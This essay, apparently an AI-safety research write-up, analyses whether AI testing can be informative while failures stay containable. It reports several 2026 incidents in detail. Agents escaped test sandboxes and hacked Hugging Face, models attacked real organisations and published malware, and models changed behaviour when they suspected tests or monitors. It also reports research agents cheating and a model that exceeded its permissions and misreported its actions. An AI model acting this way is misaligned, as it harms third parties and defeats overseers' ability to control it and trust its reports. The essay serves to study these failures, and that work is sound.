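This trend with capability is clearer than any in the results on cheating, although it covers only four models from one company. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

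Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is reliable if the model may have suspected the test. Suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is unreliable. An unreliable model would misbehave in 5 per cent of situations, but only when it doesn't suspect a test. The developers run 100 tests, and the model behaves well in all of them.

An unreliable model that never suspected a test would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of passing all 100 runs (0.95¹⁰⁰), so if the model never suspected one, the developers can lower their estimate of the probability that it is unreliable from 10 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. If it suspected a test in 96 of the runs, only the other four could have revealed the fault. An unreliable model would then pass all 100 about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴), so the estimate falls only to about 8 per cent.

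A clean result still counts slightly in the model's favour, even if the model knew it was being tested. That knowledge makes the test much less likely to find a fault, but it isn't evidence that the model has one.

Test awareness might also explain some of the improvement in Anthropic's sandbox tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise when they are being tested.

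By a rough calculation, the second explanation would require awareness of a test to shape Mythos 5.2's choices in about 92 per cent of scenarios. This assumes that Mythos 5.2 is as willing as Mythos 5 to use material from outside the sandbox, but never does so when such awareness shapes its choices. If awareness shaped its choices in 43 per cent of scenarios, the rate of using outside material would fall from 39 per cent to about 22 per cent, still above the observed 3.1 per cent.

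Improved training therefore probably explains much of the change. The calculation is only a guide, because the 43 per cent comes from a different set of tests and Mythos 5 may also have suspected that it was being tested.

Other models change their behaviour when they know someone is watching. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less of their reasoning when they learn that a monitor is present, which leaves the monitor less to read. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's short news summary *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that recognises a test may give the answers its evaluators expect.

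Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations. It went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) found that the incident had caused no real-world harm, but considered it serious.

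Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This is evidence against the explanation that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake and would have stopped if it had known the people were real. Models from other developers gave similar results.

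Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that developers count a model's misbehavior in a simulation as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing was real. Anthropic became less confident after the 2026 incidents, and its system card for Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

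## Whether one level can be both informative and containable

Mythos 5 acted against real people during a safety test, so testing an AI can do harm. Developers need to test a system capable enough that they can learn something about its successors from the result, but weak enough that they can stop it if the test goes wrong.

Safe and informative testing is possible only if tests become informative at a lower level of capability than the level at which people can no longer contain a failure. Suppose tests become informative once an AI can do a day of skilled work unaided, and people can still contain an AI that can do a week's worth. Developers can then learn what they need by testing AIs between those two levels. If tests instead became informative only at a week's work, and people could contain an AI only up to a day's, every informative test would risk a failure that people couldn't contain.

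The three views in this dispute put the thresholds in different places:

| View | Where tests become informative (I) | Where people lose control of a failure (D) | Safe range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | At human level or below | Well above human level, because nearly-as-clever AIs help to contain each new one | Wide |
| Dai's original argument | Above human level, because the AI must predict people better than people can | At or below the same point | None |
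| Yudkowsky, and Dai later | Low for ordinary faults, but for a takeover only once the AI could succeed | Where a takeover could succeed | None for the worst fault |

Commenting on *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*, Christiano agreed that some problems appear only in stronger systems, and said the main question was whether developers can fix them while working with those systems. His case therefore depends on a high D as much as on a low I.

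Each kind of fault also has its own value of I. A thousand ordinary conversations may show how often a chatbot flatters people but reveal almost nothing about whether it would seize a bank's computers if it could. Yudkowsky objects that only an AI able to take over faces the real choice, so the value of I for that fault can't be lower than D. Christiano's proposed experiment, which gives an AI a harmless chance to disable its overseer, is an attempt to lower that value of I.

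### No single human level

D depends on the safeguards as well as the AI. Safeguards that contain one AI may not contain a more capable one, and they can fail even against the first if someone uses them carelessly. An AI that can only answer yes or no is easier to contain than the same AI with an internet connection and a bank account.

Capability also varies by skill. Suppose we score an AI from 0 to 100 on research and on breaking into computers, with 50 for a typical human professional. Tests of its research become informative at 50, and its safeguards hold until its break-in score reaches 70. An AI that scores 55 for research and 40 for break-ins meets both conditions. One that scores 20 and 80 averages 50, but it is too weak at research for the tests to be informative, and its safeguards won't hold.

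This is a problem for the design in *Safe AI from question-answering*, which needs a box that is human-level on every set of questions. A real AI would meet that condition only when its weakest ability reached human level, and by then its strongest abilities might be far above human level. If AIs learn to break into computers long before they learn to judge what their users want, the first box that meets the condition will already be an expert at breaking into computers. Dai's claim that a human-level AI would be either dangerous or not generally useful fits this pattern. The problem affects approval-directed agents less, because they don't have to match people on every kind of question.

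### An AI that does safety research

Some people who believe the safe range exists want to use AI within it to automate safety research. In 2023, OpenAI set up a team to build a roughly human-level AI researcher for alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, explained the plan in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. The team aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI by mid-2027. Leike expected to get there in steps. The first AI researcher would work out how to align the next version of itself, which would then tackle harder problems.

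Leike expected the AI to take over one type of task at a time, because its strengths and weaknesses would differ from a person's. Language models could then recall more facts than any person but were poor at arithmetic. He divided alignment research into ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as running experiments, and everything else, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. He wanted to automate 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks.

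Automating the last few per cent of research work matters a great deal. If people still do 1 per cent of the work and the AI does the rest almost instantly, output can rise a hundredfold. But if choosing research directions takes up a tenth of researchers' time and the AI can't do it, output can rise only tenfold, however good the AI is at everything else.

Filan raised an objection much like Dai's. An AI that could do useful alignment research would have to be creative, plan towards goals and understand how AIs go wrong, and that combination might already be dangerous. Filan asked what problems would be left for such an AI to solve if OpenAI could make it safe.

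Leike answered that much harder problems would remain, because a superintelligent AI would work faster, at a larger scale and on far more kinds of task. He considered the danger an empirical question, which developers could study by measuring how well an AI tells coherent lies, copies itself out of the company's computers or persuades an engineer to copy it out, and comparing those skills with how much it helps with research. In other words, he wanted its useful skills to pass I before its dangerous skills reached D.

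He also thought an AI could do a lot of good work without long-term goals. For example, it could read a finished paper and suggest the next experiment, and people could combine many such small tasks into a project. An AI trained to run whole projects might be more capable, but an AI researcher used only in-house doesn't have to compete in the market, so OpenAI could accept a less capable one.

### Handing over the work

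If automated research succeeds, people may end up overseeing it in name only. Suppose AI agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day. That is 40,000 hours of work, or a full day's work for 5,000 people. An overseer who has to approve every result can only do so without checking them properly.

Supporters of a planned handover therefore want developers to decide in advance when relying on the AI would be safer than continued human oversight. They say the AI must be more capable than the people it replaces at everything the work involves, and also more trustworthy. Developers could test its capability by removing a year of safety research from its training data and seeing whether it rediscovers the results. Trustworthiness is harder to establish, because an AI that is only pretending to behave well can produce the same results as a trustworthy one.

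Under this plan, the AI only has to remain as safe as a human team would be until it has finished its task, which might be to build and check a more capable successor. Because it doesn't have to be safe at every level of ability, human researchers could concentrate on AIs close to their own level, which are easier to evaluate than superintelligent ones.

Yudkowsky objects that training an AI on its graders' approval rewards it for fooling them. Suppose graders approve 80 per cent of sound research reports and 90 per cent of reports that are wrong but persuasive. Training will push the AI towards the persuasive reports, so its approval rate will rise while its research gets worse.

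Developers can look for this weakness by planting errors in the research and counting how many the graders catch. That shows how well graders catch errors people know how to make, but a cleverer AI might make different ones. The objection is weaker when a computer can score the results without relying on anyone's opinion, and automated safety research has made clear progress on problems of this kind.

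### What automated researchers have achieved

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research and one another's results, proposed ways to retrain the model, and tried each method for about half an hour on a single chip.

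Each fault had three to five tests. A method's score on each test was the fraction of the gap between the model's old score and a perfect score that the method closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. A method that scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent couldn't succeed by ignoring one of the tests.

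For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. So for these faults, experiments on a weaker model predicted what would happen in a stronger one. This is good evidence of a low I, but the larger models were still small by 2026 standards.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults, in 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could keep the best of roughly 150 methods, whereas the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results. Still, starting from a human idea made no difference to how well the agents did.

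Another of the experiments closely resembles Leike's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable (158 against 156 on a general index of AI capability). After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The result shows that a weaker AI can help align a stronger one, but the gap in ability was small and the early version had already received some alignment training.

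A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the cheats became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### What "well-characterized" leaves out

These experiments cover only well-characterized faults, meaning those that public tests or automated audits can already measure. They leave out faults that are too new, rare or minor in current models for anyone to have written a test, even if those faults would be dangerous in a successor. They also leave out research that people have to judge, such as work on how to oversee an AI smarter than its overseers. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that automated researchers can be dangerous in this kind of work because flawed human judgement lets their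 errors through.

Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. An AI researcher can try hundreds of fixes if each takes half an hour, but far fewer if each needs a week-long test, so safety could improve more slowly than capability. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Deciding which unmeasured faults deserve attention takes research judgement, and the best model in *TASTE* matched experts' preferences only 60 per cent of the time. AI in 2026 can do much of the work in Leike's engineering category but is less reliable at choosing what to work on. Developers have already passed I for many faults they can name and measure, but nobody knows where I lies for the rest.

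### Agents that got out of their tests

The best evidence about D comes from tests that went wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's account of the attack that METR investigated. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' cybersecurity skills in environments meant to be cut off from the internet. Agents built mainly on an internal research model escaped through previously unknown security flaws and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the tests. METR, working with the research group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July.

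The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also took full control of a research cluster at OpenAI, but OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that the agents had compromised credentials on four other platforms.

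These agents were excellent at breaking into computers but often misjudged whether doing so would help them. Most had already found an answer that OpenAI's test would accept. They continued the attack for days because they had read that the published version also checked how an agent found its answer. OpenAI's version didn't, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

In response to the news, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies in a closed environment run by an outside partner. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding with the partner.

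In four of the six runs, Opus 4.7 broke into the same company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Each time, it recognised that the company was real but carried on. Mythos 5 published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them owned by a security company. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it realised that the target was real.

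On 5 August, OpenAI disclosed that two more of its models had escaped from tests (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

### How the companies responded

OpenAI locked away the research model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when OpenAI published its account on 26 August. The company now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when that model uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning. After a serious alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

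The company is also training its models to stop when a task seems impossible. The main test had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day its review found signs of a problem, and notified its partner and the affected organisations four days later. It promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on the companies that supply its tests. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the incidents also led to a temporary halt in training.

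### Contained failures or a sign that D is near

Neither company kept its agents inside the test, but people stopped the OpenAI agents before they did irreversible large-scale harm, and the damage from Anthropic's models was limited. In that sense, all these models were below D. Both companies noticed late, so it is less clear how far below D the models were.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and the alert that led to their discovery came on 19 July. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. Anthropic found its earliest incident about three months after it happened, and the two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. In either case, people would have been too late to contain a failure that became irreversible within a week.

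Better safeguards could have changed this even with the same models. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It also found that running models with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT can reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. D was low partly because OpenAI had left these protections out of the test. The monitoring estimate is probably optimistic because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this attack, and they may do worse against an unfamiliar one.

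Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models they were offline when they were not. The models got in using basic techniques, so the incidents are better evidence about Anthropic's safeguards than about its models' capabilities. OpenAI's agents got past containment that the company had tested, which is stronger evidence that capability is approaching D.

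But a false belief doesn't fully explain what Anthropic's models did. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, and in the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 often attacked even when it said real people would be harmed. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but warns that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

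Anthropic's incidents also occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If all the runs were alike, a sample of 1,000 would have had a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six.

OpenAI got early warnings, as Christiano would have predicted. An agent left its first note for other agents on 12 May, and by late May a team at the company had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. They had the system rebuilt, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed. The early signs were informative and the agents were still easy to contain, but the information didn't reach the people who could have acted on it.

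Outsiders have only part of the evidence needed to judge how close the agents came to causing worse harm. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That leaves out the first messages in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July.

The most worrying possibility is that the harm stayed small because the agents' goal was to find test answers. An AI with the same skills that was trying to stay free could have spent those eight days copying itself to other computers, though it would have needed to attract much less attention. OpenAI's agents sent so much traffic through one internal system that it crashed on 4 July, and they later interfered with one another's attacks.

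## Raising capability in steps while watching for danger

Dai, Christiano and Yudkowsky all discuss versions of the same procedure, in which developers make an AI slightly more capable, test it, fix the faults they find, and continue only if the results are acceptable. If tests become informative while the AI can still be contained, developers who follow this procedure should reach that range of capability and see warning signs before they go past it.

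Doctors do something similar when they first try a new drug on people. They give a few volunteers a very small dose, check their blood for several days, and give the next group more only if nobody has become seriously ill. Before the trial starts, they have to decide how much to raise the dose each time, what to check, which results will stop the trial, and who has the authority to stop it. AI developers who raise capability in steps have to make the same decisions.

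### Setting the rules in advance

Developers choose how much computing power and data to use in training a model, but they can't set exactly how capable it will be. An increase in capability that they expected to be small may turn out to be large, so it helps to test the model several times during training and not just at the end. Testers also have to get the model to perform at its best. If they test its hacking skills without giving it the tools that hackers use, they will underestimate what it can do.

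A capability test shows how much harm a model could do, and therefore which safeguards it needs. A behaviour test shows how often the model does things it shouldn't. Developers need both, because a well-behaved model may still need strong safeguards against misuse.

The rule for stopping can compare each model with a fixed limit or with the model before it. Suppose a developer accepts any model that misbehaves at most a tenth more often than its predecessor. A misbehaviour rate of 2 per cent could then rise to 5.2 per cent over the next ten models without anyone breaking the rule. A fixed limit prevents this drift, but someone has to choose the number before knowing what later models will be like.

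### What the companies have promised

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published policies on these decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that such policies share, including a timetable for tests, a commitment to measure a model's full abilities, internal and external oversight, and conditions for halting development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready.

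OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The company won't release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

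Anthropic had promised to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled back that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In August, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports.

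The law adds a threshold based on computing power. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements such as those of the EU's AI Act, depends partly on how much of it a model uses. Regulators can check computing power more easily than capability, but it is an indirect measure, since better training methods can make a model more dangerous without more computing power.

### OpenAI's pause in August

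On 7 August 2026, soon after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

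OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the attack, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). While its largest planned run stayed on hold, the company used smaller runs to check its safeguards and the models' behaviour. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place.

This is the stepwise procedure in practice. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Christiano's agent Y would similarly help contain agent Z.

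In the tests that followed, which model looked safer depended on what the test measured. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks, with tempting targets nearby that they weren't supposed to attack. With its usual safeguards off, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet in AISI's simulations, Astra attacked systems outside its task more often than Sol.

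The model's awareness of being tested weakens the good result further. According to the news publication Transformer, the independent evaluator Apollo Research found that Astra, which OpenAI released in September, recognised tests so often that its low rates of misbehaviour gave little evidence either way.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to put the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model. In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

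Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had become worse in two ways. It wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. If a user asked such a model to tidy a shared calendar, it might cancel a colleague's meetings without asking, then report that it had only removed duplicates.

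The two faults are worse together, because people rely on honest reports to find out when an AI has exceeded its instructions. Developers know how to test for both, so the case supports Christiano's expectation that a fault will show up while people can still correct it. But it provides little evidence about faults for which nobody has written a test.

It also shows that better behaviour in one model doesn't guarantee better behaviour in the next. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date". A minor version update reversed some of that progress, but the company's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's comparison.

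But cancelling a release doesn't stop capability from rising. According to Zeff, OpenAI turned to improving the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a model that OpenAI had never released, so a check just before release would have come too late. Bodkin and colleagues likewise argue that rules come too late if they apply only when a company offers a model to the public.

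OpenAI has moved some of its checks earlier. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment test that can block a model even from use inside the company. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any large reinforcement-learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Airlines and nuclear power stations depend on them, but OpenAI admits that it can't yet make one as rigorous for AI.

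These requirements take time. OpenAI wrote in August that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays". Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company's stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its choice but argues that no private company should decide whether to release a product this dangerous. Governments have begun to take part in these decisions. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with approval customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. But the request covered only that release and wasn't based on a general rule for when a developer should stop.

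### How far the frontier moves during a delay

A developer that stops to fix a fault falls behind any competitor that carries on. One way to estimate how far is to use METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. After a delay of t months, the frontier has therefore grown by a factor of:

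2^(t/3.6)

The last column of this table shows what would happen if progress became twice as fast.

| Length of delay | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| Two months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Six months | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| One year | 10 times | 102 times |

By this measure, OpenAI gave up about 9 per cent growth in time horizon by pausing for two weeks. A six-month pause would have given up far more, because six months of growth would raise the horizons of the best public models on METR's newer tasks from up to 27 hours to about 86 hours, or two working weeks.

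By the same formula, developers would have to test a new model about every five weeks to keep each step below 25 per cent at the current pace. A long pause can also lead to a dangerously large step. A developer that waits six months and then tries to catch up at once will more than triple its models' time horizon. Catching up safely would take at least six steps of 25 per cent, with a full set of tests after each one, while competitors moved further ahead.

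### How reliable the trend is

The calculation assumes that other developers continue at a steady pace. If they all stopped together, the frontier wouldn't move and nobody would fall behind by delaying. The pace may also be increasing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Its main estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

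Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The 3.6-month figure may also already include some of the acceleration. A doubling time of 1.8 months is therefore a warning about what could happen rather than a forecast.

The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). That would raise six-month growth from a factor of 3.2 to a factor of 4.1.

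*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested a different weakness. METR treats the time people take on each task as exactly known, although some estimates rest on very few attempts. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 27 hours might really be 12 hours or 62. This makes the trend more useful for choosing the size of a step than for setting a fixed limit, because developers who agreed to stop at 40 hours might not know whether they had already passed it.

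### Why a longer time horizon is not a wider gap

The capability gap depends on the overseer as well as the AI. Suppose a person oversees a new model with help from an older one whose time horizon is half as long. If both models' horizons double, the new model's is still twice as long as the older one's. If the person works alone, the gap grows with every new model.

Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same improvement, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AIs. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly regularly with the time people took, so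 the problem affects older models more than those of late 2026.

Even then, nobody knows how to convert a tripled time horizon into the Elo points that Engels and colleagues used to predict whether oversight would succeed. A model that can write a larger program isn't necessarily better at hiding a fault in it.

The largest difficulty is that time horizons mostly measure performance on tasks that a computer can mark. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two of METR's newer experiments, which called for more judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. In the other, models were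 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results matter for the original dispute because Dai expected AI to become powerful before it became good at philosophy. A model with a 27-hour time horizon may already be much better than its overseer at programming but still worse at recognising a sound argument about ethics, a difference that a single capability score would hide.

### The price of caution

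When Dai objected that caution would cost far more than the 1 per cent Christiano had guessed, Christiano answered that thorough checks could be very rare. Suppose a thorough check of a project costs 100 times as much as the project itself, but the overseer makes the check only once in every 10,000 projects. The average extra cost is:

100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01, or 1 per cent

The rest of the time, the AI does what it expects the overseer would approve of. Other AIs could do most of each check, so the human overseer wouldn't have to understand the whole project.

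Dai replied that the AI wouldn't know which projects the overseer would examine, so for every project it would have to predict the overseer's judgement and work out convincing arguments. If this preparation added 5 per cent to the work on each project, the total overhead, including the checks, would be 6 per cent, and making the checks rarer could never bring it below 5 per cent.

Christiano thought most of this preparation was unnecessary. An AI that has found a good plan can carry it out, and think about how to defend it only if the overseer asks. It does have to consider whether the plan has a decisive objection, but a careful planner would do that anyway. He admitted that this works only if good plans can be justified. If an AI couldn't convince its overseer that the best plan was good, he considered that a more basic failure of his design than the extra work of checking.

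His answer makes sense for ordinary decisions, such as where to buy steel. It is weaker for Dai's example of a self-improving AI, because an AI may discover that a change works long before it can explain why the change is safe.

Rare checks have another drawback that the average does not show. Suppose some projects contain a serious fault, and every check of a faulty project finds it. If the overseer checks one project in 10,000 at random, about 10,000 faulty projects will go ahead before a check finds one. That may be acceptable if the fault is a slightly wasteful design, but not if it gives the AI a way out of the company's network.

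OpenAI's experience suggests that watching for that kind of fault adds far more than 1 per cent to computing costs. Its monitors examine everything that certain models do with tools, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work. This isn't a direct test of Christiano's figure, because OpenAI checks continuously rather than rarely, and mostly with automatic monitors. But OpenAI already chose this much monitoring for models that people could still contain.

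### When competitors skip the checks

Dai thought that even a small loss of efficiency could be decisive. The best product in a market often makes a profit while the second-best loses money. AI makes this worse, since anyone can copy software. Employers who can't hire the best accountant in the city will settle for another, but if they can run a copy of the best AI, they have little reason to use one that is 99 per cent as efficient.

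Christiano accepted that a 1 per cent advantage in productivity could bring a much larger advantage in profit, but he still thought a gap that small was manageable. Governments could tax careless projects slightly, or require a minimum of human involvement from everyone, so that nobody would gain by leaving it out. Inspectors could miss some cheats, as long as they made hiding the evidence cost more than the 1 per cent that cheating saved.

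He also thought that people could simply wait. Suppose careless projects control 10 per cent of the world's resources, and their advantage makes them grow 1 per cent faster. By the time everyone else has grown 1,000 times richer, the careless projects have grown 1,000^1.01, or about 1,072 times. Their share is then:

(10 × 1,072) ÷ (10 × 1,072 + 90 × 1,000) ≈ 0.106, or about 11 per cent

If they grew 20 per cent faster, they would own 31 per cent by the same calculation, and if they grew twice as fast, they would own 99 per cent. Christiano's optimism therefore depends on a small gap, as he acknowledged. He said he would regard a large loss of efficiency as a failure of his approach.

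Dai doubted that anyone could enforce such rules. Safety is a matter of degree, so regulators would have to decide how much caution is enough. A project that skips its checks may look, from outside, like one that has had a good idea. Someone could also copy a safe AI, make themselves its overseer and remove the checks.

Developers in 2026 were making arguments very similar to Dai's. Axios quotes a passage from Anthropic's revised policy about what would happen if one developer paused alone. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff in September about a voluntary pause with rival companies. The leading companies had also signed a joint letter about pacing their work, though Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

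吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, reports that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. This shows why a company that delays a model can't count on its competitors to wait. It doesn't show that Anthropic was careless, since its model may have deserved to pass.

OpenAI has since proposed something close to Christiano's solution. In *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it suggests that all the leading companies agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The first check would examine how well people can monitor a model. To place models on a common scale, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always guessed among 20 equally likely words would have a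 perplexity of 20, and a better model would have a lower one.

The proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold should be or what a company must do to pass it. Dai expected people to disagree about these details. Another drawback of perplexity is that a model's skill at predicting text doesn't show whether it will stay within its instructions.

### Making researchers explain their work

Most of these checks examine the AI, but Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which examine the people responsible for it. If AI agents do most of a company's research and nobody understands the results, the staff can't judge whether the next step is safe, even if they formally approve it.

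An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, such as a new dataset or a change in the training method. The people who directed the work and accepted its results would have to explain it without help from AI, even if hundreds of AI agents had carried it out. The audit resembles a doctoral oral exam, except that a team can divide the questions among its members as long as someone understands each important part.

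The auditors would expect the team to thoroughly understand the design, how the system behaves and how the work was done, and to know the main findings well. They wouldn't expect anyone to explain what happens inside the model, since nobody in the industry can fully do that. A team that failed would have to stop that work, and any release that depended on it, until it fixed the problem. A department that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything and might have to withdraw earlier work.

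Auditing a sample would be enough to find a widespread problem. Suppose a laboratory completes 500 pieces of research, and its staff don't understand 100 of them. Ten random audits would have about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one of these (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But if there were only one such piece, ten audits would have a 2 per cent chance of finding it.

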